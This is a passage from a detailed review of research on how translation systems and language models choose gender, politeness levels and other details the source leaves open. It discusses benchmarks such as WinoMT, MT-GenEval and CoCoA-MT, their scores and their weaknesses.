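Another objection is that in languages like Spanish and Italian, a masculine form may be generic. The Basque study attributes part of the pattern to this convention. *ConGA* counts every masculine form as masculine, never as neutral, which may overstate the bias for groups. In one of its sentences, "they were completely convinced of his guilt" became "erano completamente convinti". Italian speakers normally use this masculine plural for a mixed group, so few readers would conclude that everyone involved was a man.

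The masculine generic can't explain everything, though. It doesn't account for "he" in translations from Hungarian into English, because English has "they". A system that consistently followed the convention would also use the masculine for nurses. When the text makes clear that a particular person is a woman, the convention doesn't apply, and only the feminine is right under either standard.

### WinoMT and sentences with a cue

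WinoMT is the most common test of whether translation systems use gender cues in the text. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) built it in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* from two earlier sets of English sentences, Winogender and WinoBias. Those sets were written to test whether software can work out which person a pronoun refers to. A typical sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." "Her" must refer to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should have "la doctora". People agree on who the pronoun refers to in such sentences about 95% of the time.

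WinoMT has 3,888 sentences. The key person is a man in 1,826 of them, a woman in 1,822, and someone with a neutral pronoun in 240. Based on US employment data, about half of the sentences with "he" or "she" match the gender stereotype for the job, and the rest go against it.

A program scores each translation by matching the English and translated words to find the one that stands for "doctor". It then identifies the word's gender from the article or the ending and compares it with the English pronoun. This requires no human translation, so researchers can easily add languages. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) adapted the test to German source sentences and found that bias persisted in five translation models and a general-purpose language model. When Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check a sample, the program's results matched theirs 87% of the time, close to the 90% agreement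 between the speakers.

They reported three numbers for each system. *Accuracy* is the share of sentences with the right gender. ΔG is the score for men minus the score for women. ΔS is the score for sentences that match the stereotype minus the score for those that go against it. (The two differences use F1 scores, which combine how often the forms that a system produces are right with how many of the required forms it produces.) A high ΔG indicates a general masculine default, and a high ΔS indicates stereotyping. Four of the 2019 results show how far apart the two can be:

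| System and target language | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google Translate, Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |

A single figure for "gender bias" would hide differences in how systems choose gender. Microsoft's German translations treated men and women equally well on average but depended heavily on stereotypes, while SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had a strong masculine default and little stereotyping.

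The accuracy figures are worse than they look. A system that ignored the pronoun and always wrote the masculine would get 47% on WinoMT, because that is the share of sentences about men. Google Translate scored lower than that in Italian, partly because the scoring program counts a translation as wrong if it can't detect a gender.

Stanovsky and colleagues also added "pretty" before the women's job titles and "handsome" before the men's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53% to 64% in Spanish and from 38% to 49% in Russian. The pronouns already indicated gender, so the adjectives added no new information. Evidently, a stereotyped adjective next to the noun affected the translation in sentences where a pronoun further away had not.

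WinoMT's sentences follow a few simple templates, so a system might do better or worse on ordinary text, but the failures also occur outside those templates. *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (2022) tested models on more varied sentence structures and 20 target languages, and none reliably chose the right gender for occupations.

### Natural text and cues in an earlier sentence

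*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) uses Wikipedia text to test translation from English into eight languages. One part contains 300 pairs of passages. To make a pair, annotators took a passage such as "Her family moved to the midwest where she was educated" and rewrote it about a man, so that "éduquée" in the French translation should become "éduqué". A system gets credit only if both versions are right, so one that always uses the masculine scores zero instead of 50%.

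The other part puts the cue in one of the two preceding sentences. For example, "The librarian is then run over by a car" doesn't reveal the librarian's gender, but the sentence before it uses "he". It has 1,100 such examples, half about women and half about men. Professional translators judged the output of three commercial systems on a sample of them. The share of translations with the right gender ranged from 50.5% in Arabic to 61.3% in Hindi, both for the same system, while guessing would give 50%. The systems of 2022 therefore made almost no use of the earlier sentences.

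Human judges are expensive, so MT-GenEval also has an automatic score. Each example comes with a correct human translation and a copy in which only the gender has changed. The score takes the words that appear only in the wrong-gender copy,

unique = (words in the wrong-gender copy) \ (words in the correct translation),

and marks a system's translation as incorrect if it contains any of them. For the librarian, who is a man, these words include "bibliotecaria" and "atropellada" ("run over", feminine). Any translation without them passes.

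The score therefore gives an empty output full marks, because it contains no wrong words. A translation also gets full marks if it leaves out the librarian or uses a feminine synonym that the human translator didn't use. For ordinary output the score works reasonably well. Currey and colleagues compared it with human judgements on the second part of the test and found F-scores from 0.80 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a system trained to maximise the score could raise it by producing less text, so the score should be used alongside a measure of translation quality.

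The rule may also help explain why a German model scored above chance without seeing the cue. Currey and colleagues trained the model to translate each sentence separately, so it should have scored about 50%, but its automatic score was 66.7%. They suggest that such models pick up other words that tend to go with one gender. Translations that avoided the listed words altogether could also have raised the score. A model they trained to use neighbouring sentences scored 73.6%, so seeing the cue added only about seven points.

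MT-GenEval can also show whether gender affects the rest of a translation. Averaged over the eight languages, the commercial systems scored 9.6 BLEU points higher for passages about men than for otherwise identical passages about women, although the gap in Arabic was close to zero. Wrong gender endings account for some of the gap, since each one reduces the word overlap that BLEU measures. But a German speaker who checked the passages with the largest gaps found that most of the paired translations also differed in parts unrelated to gender. For example, one research model translated "I wanted my father back" as "I wanted my father", but "I wanted my mother back" as "I took care of my mother".

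### Does the cue change the answer?

Ordinary accuracy can't show whether a system used a cue. A system that makes every librarian a woman is right about "the librarian … she", but it would have written the same thing without the pronoun. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), Manna and her co-authors addressed this with *minimal pair accuracy*. They paired WinoMT sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" and counted a pair as correct only if both translations had the right gender:

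minimal pair accuracy = (pairs with both translations right) ÷ (all pairs).

This is the same all-or-nothing rule that MT-GenEval applies to its rewritten passages.

In their 2026 study, Manna and colleagues added a measure of what a model does without a cue. They made a neutralised copy of WinoMT by replacing "he" and "she" with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." *Prior Bias* is the share of masculine and feminine forms that a model then produces:

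masculine Prior Bias = masculine forms ÷ (masculine forms + feminine forms).

Translations with no detectable gender don't count. WinoMT's occupations are split about evenly between stereotypically male and female, so a model that followed stereotypes perfectly would score around 50% on Prior Bias. The metric therefore mainly measures the general masculine default and can miss stereotyping completely. Minimal pair accuracy does detect it, because a model that always follows stereotypes gets every pair wrong.

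The study compared Llama 2 with two models built from it. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on ordinary and parallel text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after *instruction tuning* on translation tasks, meaning training on example requests paired with good responses. The table also includes the three older encoder-decoder systems, for which the study didn't report Prior Bias.

| Model (English to Italian) | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine Prior Bias |
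|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| OPUS-MT | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | not reported |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | not reported |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | not reported |

Llama 2 had an overall accuracy of 48.9%, but it used the pronoun to get both versions right in only 13.1% of pairs. Some gap is inevitable, since getting two translations right is harder than getting one. Llama 2 was correct for 64.8% of the sentences that match a stereotype and 40.1% of those that go against one. If success on one version of a pair were unrelated to success on the other, it would have got about 26% of pairs right (0.648 × 0.401), twice the actual figure. When it got one version right, it was therefore more likely to get the other wrong, which is what happens when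 a model gives each job a fixed gender.

Of the pairs that Llama 2 got right, 73% involved stereotypically female jobs. The model could produce both masculine and feminine forms for these jobs, but it rarely produced the feminine for stereotypically male ones. Neither Llama 2 nor TowerBase ever translated "mechanic" as "la meccanica". "She" therefore affected the translation mainly when the job was stereotypically female.

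Further training on translation data left TowerBase slightly worse than Llama 2 on most of these measures, although such training is known to improve translation quality in general. Instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy for women, tripled minimal pair accuracy, and reduced masculine Prior Bias by ten points. After this tuning, stereotypically male jobs made up half of the correct pairs.

Accuracy for men fell from 78.4% to 72.9%, so part of the change was a general shift towards feminine forms. But TowerInstruct gained 29 points on women while losing only 6 on men, and a model that just wrote the feminine more often would lose about as much as it gained. TowerInstruct also got both versions right in 36.7% of pairs, close to the 38% that would be expected if its accuracy on one version were independent of its accuracy on the other. It therefore no longer showed Llama 2's strong tendency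 to get one version right at the expense of the other.

This result comes from one family of models and one language pair. TowerInstruct was also prompted in a chat format, while the others got plain text. Manna and colleagues don't know which part of the tuning caused the improvement. Even after tuning, the model chose the masculine three times in four when there was no cue, and the much older mBART still did slightly better on minimal pairs.

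### Inside the model

Manna and colleagues also looked for signs of the cue inside the three language models. As a model writes each word, *attention heads* give every earlier word a weight that determines how much it contributes to the current step. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads. The researchers measured how much weight each head gave to "she" or "her" while the model was writing the Italian job title and its article. For each model, they used 195 pairs, all of which it had translated correctly.

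A few heads in the middle layers gave the pronoun far more weight than other heads did. In one of them (layer 15, head 10), the average weight rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The weight in this head was at most 0.04 when the model was writing the title of the other person in the sentence, whom the pronoun didn't refer to, so the head wasn't just reacting to any pronoun. Masculine pronouns generally got less weight, which fits a model that writes the masculine by default and needs evidence only to write another gender.

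Most of the increase came between Llama 2 and TowerBase, but the translations improved only with TowerInstruct. Manna and colleagues conclude that translation training taught the model to find the cue and instruction tuning taught it to use it.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour, and Manna and colleagues acknowledge that theirs show only a correlation. The study also examined only correct pairs, so it doesn't show whether the same heads give "she" less weight when the model writes the masculine. If they give it just as much, the weights can't explain why the model succeeds elsewhere. A stronger test would be to change the weights directly and see whether the gender of the translation changes.

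### What the tests count as wrong

WinoMT counts a translation with no detectable gender as an error. These made up 9.4% of Llama 2's translations, 10.3% of TowerBase's and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. Some were bad translations that left out the person. In others, the scoring program failed to match the words or couldn't detect the gender, for example because Italian uses the article "l'" for both masculine and feminine nouns before a vowel. Manna and colleagues say that their conclusions would hold even if all of these translations were right. But since about a tenth of the translations have no detectable gender, differences of a few points between models mean little.

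The two tests also treat neutral wording in opposite ways. If an Italian translation avoided marking the librarian's gender, WinoMT would count it as an error and MT-GenEval would accept it. A system trained to write neutrally could therefore rank near the bottom on WinoMT and near the top on MT-GenEval. Neither test distinguishes a skilful neutral translation from an accidental omission.

Both tests also rest on the assumption that everyone is a man or a woman. MT-GenEval includes no one else. WinoMT's 240 sentences with neutral pronouns seem only to lower the scores. The overall accuracies that Manna and colleagues report match their figures for men and women only if every neutral sentence counted as wrong. If so, a model that got every "he" and "she" right would still score only 94%.

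Some test items are also unfair. Stanovsky and colleagues note that the Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and the French "soldat" (soldier) have no feminine form, so a translator who uses the normal word to describe a woman can lose a point. Human annotators have biases too. An annotator making the MT-GenEval pairs changed "nurse" to "male nurse" in the version about a man, although "nurse" is already neutral in English.

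The flaws in WinoMT don't cast doubt on the main finding. They mostly affect men and women alike, so they can't explain why Llama 2 was right about 81% of the men and 23% of the women. They matter more for small differences between systems, and for claims that a system has solved the problem because it scores well on one test.

### What about current models?

Few published results cover frontier systems. The three language models that Manna and colleagues studied have seven billion parameters each and are based on a model released in 2023, so they are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The Basque study tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are more recent, but newer models have replaced them too. It ran GPT-5 with reasoning set to the minimum. Its test sentences also contained no gender cues, so the results show the models' defaults, not how well they use a cue such as a pronoun.

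Manna and colleagues give two examples of ChatGPT mistranslating sentences that contained a gender cue in September 2025. It translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" with the feminine "la governante" and a farmer referred to as "she" with the masculine "il contadino". The researchers chose these sentences to illustrate the problem, so the examples show that such errors still happened, but not how often.

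Current frontier models probably make fewer of these mistakes than Llama 2 did, because they understand English far better and would have little trouble explaining whom "her" refers to in a WinoMT sentence. But general ability doesn't reliably predict accuracy on gender, since TowerBase translated better than Llama 2 without getting any better at gender.

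## Which level of politeness do systems choose, and can it be set?

Translation systems lean towards formal or informal wording depending on the target language and the kind of text. In languages with two levels of politeness, such as German and Spanish, a short instruction usually changes the level they use. Control is less reliable in Korean and Japanese, which have more levels, and the standard tests measure it poorly in those languages.

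### Why politeness differs from gender

The right word for "you" depends on who is speaking, unlike the gender of the person addressed. In German, a doctor's sister calls her "du" and most of her patients call her "Sie", so facts about the doctor alone can't determine which is correct. Wrongly calling her "du" is impolite, but it doesn't state anything false about her, as using the wrong gender would.

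The standards that researchers use for gender therefore don't apply to formality. No census figures exist for comparison, and there is little reason to want an equal split between "du" and "Sie". A system that always used "Sie" in bank letters and "du" in children's games would be correct, even though it never varied its choice within either setting.

Languages also differ in what they change to mark formality. *CoCoA-MT* (Nădejde, Currey and colleagues, 2022) gives the informal German sentence "Könntest du bitte deinen Vornamen angeben?" ("could you give your first name, please?"). The formal version, "Könnten Sie bitte Ihren Vornamen angeben?", changes the verb form, pronoun and possessive. Hindi can change much less. In an example from IWSLT, the Hindi for "don't blame yourself" ends in "de" when informal and "dẽ" when formal, a difference of one dot in writing. In Japanese, a waiter's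 "please follow me to your table" ends in "tsuite kite" informally, "tsuite kite kudasai" formally, and "tsuite irashite kudasai" when the waiter shows the guest special respect.

### What systems choose without an instruction

CoCoA-MT is a collection of English sentences, each with a formal and an informal translation into several languages. The sentences come from written chats about topics such as books and sport, transcribed phone conversations, and simulated customer-support calls. Nădejde and colleagues ran 300 of them through two commercial translation systems and had professional translators label the output.

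| Target language | System A: formal | System A: informal | System B: formal | System B: informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 45.7% | 46.0% | 49.8% | 39.8% |
| French | 68.6% | 24.6% | 72.7% | 18.6% |
| Spanish | 26.8% | 67.4% | 28.0% | 66.1% |
| Italian | 3.7% | 74.9% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Hindi | 81.7% | 3.2% | 87.7% | 5.2% |
| Japanese | 29.0% | 42.2% | 73.8% | 1.7% |

Most of the remaining translations were neutral, mixed two levels, or lacked a required politeness marker. Mixed levels and missing markers affected at least a fifth of the Japanese output from both systems.

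Some of the variation between languages may follow real customs, but customs can't explain why two systems had very different defaults when translating the same sentences into Japanese. The near-even split in German means that a system translating a conversation one sentence at a time could call the same person "du" in one line and "Sie" in the next.

Results also vary widely between settings, which these totals don't show. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) ran CoCoA-MT on Gemma-3-27B, an openly available language model from Google, as part of a wider study of translation briefs, *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*. The table shows what share of the translations with a recognisable marker were formal when the prompt didn't mention politeness.

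| Target language | Topical chat | Phone conversations | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.6% | 9.9% | 78.0% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 6.2% | 56.3% |
| French | 65.8% | 59.7% | 95.3% |
| Hindi | 68.2% | 51.8% | 95.0% |
| Italian | 1.4% | 3.9% | 29.4% |
| Japanese | 36.8% | 26.7% | 69.9% |
| Dutch | 0.0% | 4.3% | 29.4% |

Presumably the businesslike wording of the call-centre sentences influenced the model. None of the sentences specifies how well the speakers know each other, but a human translator would treat such wording as evidence too. A default that shifts with the setting is more useful than a fixed one.

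Merx and colleagues compared these rates with another language model's scores for how well uninstructed translations suited their purpose. Across the seven languages, those with more formal defaults tended to have lower scores for social media posts (a rank correlation of −0.96) and speech (−0.82). There was almost no relation for news (−0.07), where formal wording is normal. But seven languages is a small sample, and languages such as Dutch and Hindi differ in much more than their defaults, so formality may not have caused the poor fit.

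### Teaching a system to follow a politeness tag

Researchers proposed a politeness option for rule-based translators in the 1990s, and the commercial system SYSTRAN had one by 2004. A neural translator has to learn the option from examples because it has no rule to switch on or off. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) taught a system the option using English-German film subtitles. They added a tag, an artificial word meaning "polite" or "informal", to the end of the English sentence.

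A program chose the tag for each training sentence by checking its German translation. It labelled the sentence informal if the German contained a pronoun such as "du" or an imperative such as "ruf" ("call"), and polite if it contained "Sie" as a form of address. At the start of a sentence "Sie" can also mean "she" or "they", so the program counted it there only if the English contained "you" or "your". Of 5.58 million sentence pairs, it labelled 0.48 million polite and 1.09 million informal, and treated the rest as neutral.

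Sennrich and colleagues gave each labelled sentence its tag only half of the time, because a model trained with a tag on every such sentence might translate badly without one. They also put a random tag on half of the neutral sentences. Otherwise tags would have appeared only when the German addressed someone, and the model could have learned to add "du" or "Sie" where nobody was addressed.

They tested the model on 2,000 subtitles with "you" in the English, and the same program labelled the output.

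| Tag | Polite | Informal | Neutral | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 351 | 1,471 | 178 | 20.7 |
| Polite | 1,728 | 64 | 208 | 17.9 |
| Informal | 28 | 1,831 | 141 | 20.2 |
| Same level as the human translation | 567 | 1,272 | 161 | 23.9 |
| (Human translation) | 524 | 1,047 | 429 | – |

Excluding neutral sentences, 33% of the human translations were polite, compared with only 19% of those from the model without a tag. The training text was 31% polite by the same count, so the model exaggerated the preference for the more common, informal form, as systems often do with gender.

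The tag worked, but it only shifts the model's probabilities, and strong evidence in the sentence can outweigh it. With the polite tag, "You foolish boy" was still translated as the informal "Du dummer Junge", which is surely right. On a random sample of subtitles, many of which had no "you", the polite tag barely changed the number of neutral translations (1,386 against 1,385), so the model had learned to ignore the tag where it didn't apply.

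Using any single politeness level throughout lowered BLEU. The score rose only when each sentence's tag matched the politeness of its human translation. Film characters don't all address each other the same way, so one setting for a whole document suits a company's letters better than a film script. The same limit applies to any product with a single formality switch, including the one DeepL offered by 2022.

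### Learning from matched pairs

Sennrich's method needs labelling rules for each language and a lot of text containing both levels of politeness. Nădejde and colleagues instead used a small number of hand-made examples, based on 400 English sentences for most languages and 1,000 for Japanese. Professional translators wrote the formal version first, then changed only what was needed to make it informal, and marked the words that expressed the difference in formality.

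Each English sentence then appeared twice in training, once with a formal tag and the formal translation, and once with an informal tag and the informal translation. The tags began as random numbers, and because the two copies were otherwise nearly identical, the model could reduce its errors only by linking each tag to the words that changed. Nădejde and colleagues repeated the examples five times and mixed in an equal number of ordinary sentence pairs to preserve general translation quality, which hardly changed in most languages.

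To score the result, a program looks for the marked words. It calls a translation formal if it contains at least one marked phrase from the formal version and none from the informal version, and applies the reverse rule for informal. The score, *matched accuracy* or M-Acc, is

M-Acc (formal) = formal translations ÷ (formal translations + informal translations)

when the user has asked for formal output, and the equivalent for informal. A system that ignores the tag produces the same translations both times, so its two scores add up to 100% and their average is 50%.

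The trained models averaged 82% on chats and phone conversations, the kinds of text in their training examples. On call-centre sentences, which the examples didn't include, they scored 91% when asked for formal translations but 54% when asked for informal ones. In French, the informal score was 13%. Before this training, the French model had used "vous" in every call-centre sentence that the program could classify, and 400 examples from other settings did little to change that.

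### The translations that the score leaves out

M-Acc excludes any translation that the program can't classify. Suppose a user asks for 100 formal translations and gets 57 recognisably formal ones, 3 informal ones and 40 that the program can't classify. M-Acc is then 57 ÷ 60, or 95%.

Some of the missing 40 may be good translations that express the right level in words the human translator didn't use. Others may avoid the choice with neutral wording. But a translation that mixes "du" and "Sie" is also left out because it contains markers from both versions, so the score often doesn't reflect the inconsistency that a reader would find most jarring.

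Nădejde and colleagues checked the program against the professional translators' labels. On average, it was right for 90% of the translations it called formal or informal, but it found only 64% of those the translators had labelled that way. In Japanese the figures were 70% and 49%. When Merx and colleagues used the score on Gemma's translations, it covered 81% of the Dutch, 72% of the German and 39% of the Japanese.

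For this reason, Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues (2026) added a stricter score in *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization*. With sixteen examples in its prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet, an older language model from Anthropic, got 98.7% on M-Acc but 70.3% on the stricter score. The true rate at which it produced the requested formality probably lies between the two, since the program fails to recognise many correct translations. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues also note that CoCoA-MT expresses formality mostly through personal pronouns. A chatty translation that used "Sie" would therefore pass as formal.

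### More than two levels

IWSLT based its 2022 competition on CoCoA-MT. Entrants received training examples for German, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese but none for Italian and Russian, where their systems had to transfer what they had learned from other languages. Both this transfer and languages with many levels of politeness proved difficult.

The 2023 competition, IWSLT's *Formality track*, therefore added Korean and Vietnamese. Its organisers trained a baseline system with Nădejde's method. In Vietnamese, its M-Acc was 99% for formal requests and 98% for informal ones, but in Korean it was 28.5% and 80.4%. The organisers also used an automatic classifier to classify each translation as a whole, without looking for marked words. By this measure, the Korean system scored 54.6% for formal requests and 57.6% for informal ones. It did better with informal requests on both measures, though only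 slightly with the classifier. Its average on each measure was about 55%, barely above the 50% that a system ignoring the request would average.

A language model with sixteen examples in its prompt followed the Korean requests much better, scoring 78% and 98% on M-Acc. But its translations were worse, with a BLEU score of about 5, compared with 11 for the baseline.

A Korean sentence can show different levels of respect for two people at once, which helps to explain the difficulty. In one of IWSLT's examples, "Did your mom know you were throwing the party?", both Korean versions use a verb form that honours the mother, and only the ending and the word for "you" change with the listener.

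Scoring with two categories also misses errors between neighbouring levels. Nădejde and colleagues collected some respectful Japanese translations but tested only the informal and formal ones, so their results don't show whether a system can produce the respectful language a waiter should use with a guest. In *Towards better evaluation for Formality-Controlled English-Japanese Machine Translation*, Marrese-Taylor, Wang and Matsuo (2023) proposed a classifier with three categories instead.

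Language models can struggle to tell such levels apart even when used as judges. In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) studied Korean voice assistants for cars, which have to keep to one of three speech levels, and found that current language models did this unreliably. The models used as judges agreed with human labels only 69% of the time, mostly because they confused the two politer levels. Adding a simple check of the sentence endings raised agreement to 94%. *LoCar* doesn't involve translation, but a translator into Korean has to produce the same endings.

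### Describing a situation instead of naming a level

A tag requires the user to know which level is right. Merx and colleagues tested whether Gemma could infer the level from a description of who was talking to whom. Its average M-Acc over eight languages was 95.0% when it was instructed to use a formal or informal register, and 93.1% when it was given a description that never mentioned formality. Chance is 50%, so the description produced 96% of the instruction's gain over chance (43.1 points compared with 45.0).

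A longer brief that gave the audience and type of text as well as the register scored lower. It averaged about 88% across the eight languages, with the lowest scores in Hindi, French and Japanese, where Gemma's default in chat was most formal. Perhaps the extra details sometimes conflicted with the named register.

The 93.1% depends on a change that the researchers made after seeing their first results. For topical chat, they had originally described the formal setting as a public discussion forum where two people had just met. Gemma's response varied greatly by language:

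| Target language | Formal with no instruction | Formal with the forum description |
|---|---|---|
| German | 10.6% | 7.4% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Italian | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Hindi | 68.2% | 89.8% |
| Japanese | 36.8% | 72.3% |

Gemma translated these sentences into formal German in every scored case when told to use a formal register. When given the forum description, it used the informal "du", which the test counted as a failure. But Germans, Spaniards and Italians usually address strangers online informally, while Hindi and Japanese grammar calls for deference to a stranger. On that view, the model was mostly right, and the test should not have required the same level of formality in every language.

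Merx and colleagues conclude that Gemma applies the norms of each language. The Hindi and Japanese results support this, because the description made those translations much more formal. The German, Spanish and Italian results are weaker evidence. Gemma already wrote informally in those languages, and the description changed almost nothing, so Gemma may have kept to its default.

The researchers replaced the forum with a professional conference, which made 77.5% to 100% of the scored translations formal, depending on the language. They left the other descriptions unchanged and reported both versions. The 93.1% therefore measures how well the model handles situations that call for the same level in nearly every language, rather than situations where customs differ.

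### Respect for people who aren't present

Hindi and Bengali also mark respect for the person a sentence is about. "She is a doctor" can be "ve chikitsak hain" in Hindi, with honorific forms, or "vaha chikitsak hai" without them. Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (*Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, 2025) used GPT-4o to identify these forms in about 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. The articles used honorifics for 77.9% of their subjects in Hindi and 86.6% in Bengali.

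Famous people received honorifics more often, and infamous people, children and foreigners less often. The ratios that Mukherjee and colleagues report imply that about 82% of men and 68% of women received them in Hindi. The gap was smaller in Bengali, at 88% and 85%. Malala Yousafzai, the campaigner for girls' education, has honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi. A system trained on such text can therefore refer to women less respectfully than men, even when it gets their gender right.

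Mukherjee and colleagues then had six language models write English paragraphs about people and translate them. Some paragraphs were about a named person from Wikipedia. The others were about a fictional character with a made-up name, and the translation prompt for these didn't mention a name. The table gives the share of translations with honorifics.

| Model | Hindi, real name | Hindi, invented person | Bengali, real name | Bengali, invented person |
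|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.1% | 60.8% | 48.8% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 37.9% | 57.2% | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Gemma | 49.9% | 74.3% | 46.5% | 86.8% |
| Mistral | 28.8% | 67.9% | 35.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 64.0% | 83.5% | 63.2% | 79.2% |
| Krutrim-2 | 35.1% | 75.0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |

In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the models used fewer honorifics for real people than for invented ones. The difference ranged from about 40 percentage points for Mistral and Krutrim-2 to almost nothing for GPT-4o in Bengali. The name may not be the cause, because the invented characters also had different life stories, which the models made up. A better test would change only the name in an otherwise identical paragraph.

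Going through English also seems to reduce the use of honorifics. GPT-4o used them 85.3% of the time when it wrote about named people directly in Bengali, compared with 48.8% when it translated its own English paragraphs about the same people. The English paragraphs still identified the person but contained no honorific forms to carry over.

Native speakers don't always agree on the right form either, so for some people no single form is right. Mukherjee and colleagues asked two Hindi speakers and two Bengali speakers which form they would use for 100 people if writing a similar article. Their agreement scores were 0.75 in Hindi and 0.60 in Bengali, where 1 is perfect agreement. The speakers had agreed far more closely (0.97 and 0.89) about which form a given article used.

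### A training recipe from 2026

Developers now build formality control into language models with methods that still resemble the 2016 tag. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard et al., 2026) describes a translation model from the company Cohere. In early human evaluations, the model struggled to keep to an expected tone and level of formality, so the developers made training data for eight languages, including Dutch, Polish, Japanese and Korean.

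The researchers started with social text in each language. A language model labelled each sample formal, informal or ambivalent, based on both style and grammar, and an older translation system then translated the samples into English. Each training example used the English as the source and the original text as its translation, along with the formality label. During training, a plain-language instruction stating the label replaced the artificial tag.

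As in Sennrich's method, the label comes from the target-language text and the model learns to connect it with a request. The main differences are that a language model replaces the hand-written rules and users can phrase the request in ordinary words. Cohere also varied the wording of its translation prompts, because a model trained on one fixed phrase tends to depend on it.

In the last stage of training, the developers added a small set of examples that combined several instructions, such as a formality level with particular terms or formatting. A judge model compared several translations of each text, and the system learned to prefer the one that followed the instructions best over the one that followed them worst. The main results cover overall quality, terminology, long documents and formats such as web pages, but they don't score formality separately, so they don't show how much this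 training helped with it.

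## What other missing details do systems fill in?

Translation systems also have to fill in details such as how many people "you" refers to, which meaning a word has, and whether a brother is older or younger. Where researchers have tested this, systems tend to choose a common reading, sometimes even when the text rules it out. There is much less evidence than for gender, though, and hardly any for some of these details.

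The last column of the table shows whether a translator could leave the matter open.

| Missing detail | Example | Possible translations | Way to leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of listeners | "You are here", into German | "du bist hier" (one person); "ihr seid hier" (several) | "Sie sind hier", but only by being polite |
| Word sense | "river", into French | "fleuve" (reaches the sea); "rivière" (joins another river) | "cours d'eau" ("watercourse"), which sounds technical |
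| Omitted subject | Chinese "kànjiàn le" ("saw"), into English | "I saw him"; "she saw them"; many others | Usually none |
| Who "we" includes | "We won", into Indonesian | "kita menang" (you and I); "kami menang" (not you) | Dropping the pronoun in casual speech |
| Age of a relative | "my brother", into Hungarian | "bátyám" (older); "öcsém" (younger) | "testvérem" ("my sibling") |
| Regional variety | "the bus", into Portuguese | "o autocarro" (Portugal); "o ônibus" (Brazil) | None for this word |
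| Date order | "03/04/2026", into German | 3 April; 4 March | Copying the digits |

### Obligatory and optional choices

Some of these choices are obligatory: an English sentence normally needs a subject, so a translator has to supply one when the Chinese leaves it out. Others are optional. Portuguese grammar doesn't require a text to sound Brazilian or European, and many sentences read the same in Brazil and Portugal. Much of register, the general tone of a text, is also optional, since many ordinary phrases work in a message to either a friend or a bank. A system could often avoid choosing a region or tone by using wording common to both.

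A single word can turn an optional choice into an obligatory one, as "bus" does in Portuguese. Whether a choice is obligatory also depends on the target language. Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* that a Hungarian translator can use the general word for a sibling, but Mongolian has no such word. A translator working into Mongolian must therefore choose whether "my brother" is older or younger.

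### One listener or several

"You are here" has four readings because "you" can be singular or plural, and informal or formal. Fairslator's *Why machine translation has a problem with 'you'* explains that French has only two forms for these readings and German has three. No German pronoun covers more than two of the readings, but the French "vous" covers three, so a system that always wrote "vous" would be wrong only when "you" means one person addressed informally.

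*Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation with Black-box Context Injection* (Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg, 2019) measured the default in Hebrew, which has separate singular and plural forms of "you". The researchers took 1,244 sentences from a stand-up show, in which the comedian Sarah Silverman addresses an audience, and ran them through Google Translate one at a time. It used the plural far less often than the human-made Hebrew subtitles did. When the researchers put a phrase such as "She said to them:" before each sentence, the share of plurals rose close to that of the subtitles. The system could evidently produce the plural but had lacked the context to choose it. Addressing an audience is unusual, however, and the singular may be a reasonable guess in ordinary conversation.

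*MTCue* (2023) uses an English-Polish test that varies the number of listeners, along with formality and the gender of the speaker and listeners, which gives 38 possible situations.

### Common and rare meanings of a word

Most research on word sense uses sentences that contain a cue to the intended meaning. For example, the German word "Gericht" can mean a court or a dish. *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues, 2020) includes a test sentence in which last night's "Gericht" was delicious, so only "dish" makes sense.

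The most thorough test of this kind is DiBiMT, which Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024) describe in *DIBIMT*. It has 667 English sentences, such as "He poured a shot of whiskey", and covers translation into eight languages. For each ambiguous word, annotators listed good and bad translations. In Italian, "goccio" (a drop) is good and "sparo" (a gunshot) is bad. A program then searches each translation for the listed words and calculates

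accuracy = good translations ÷ (good translations + bad translations).

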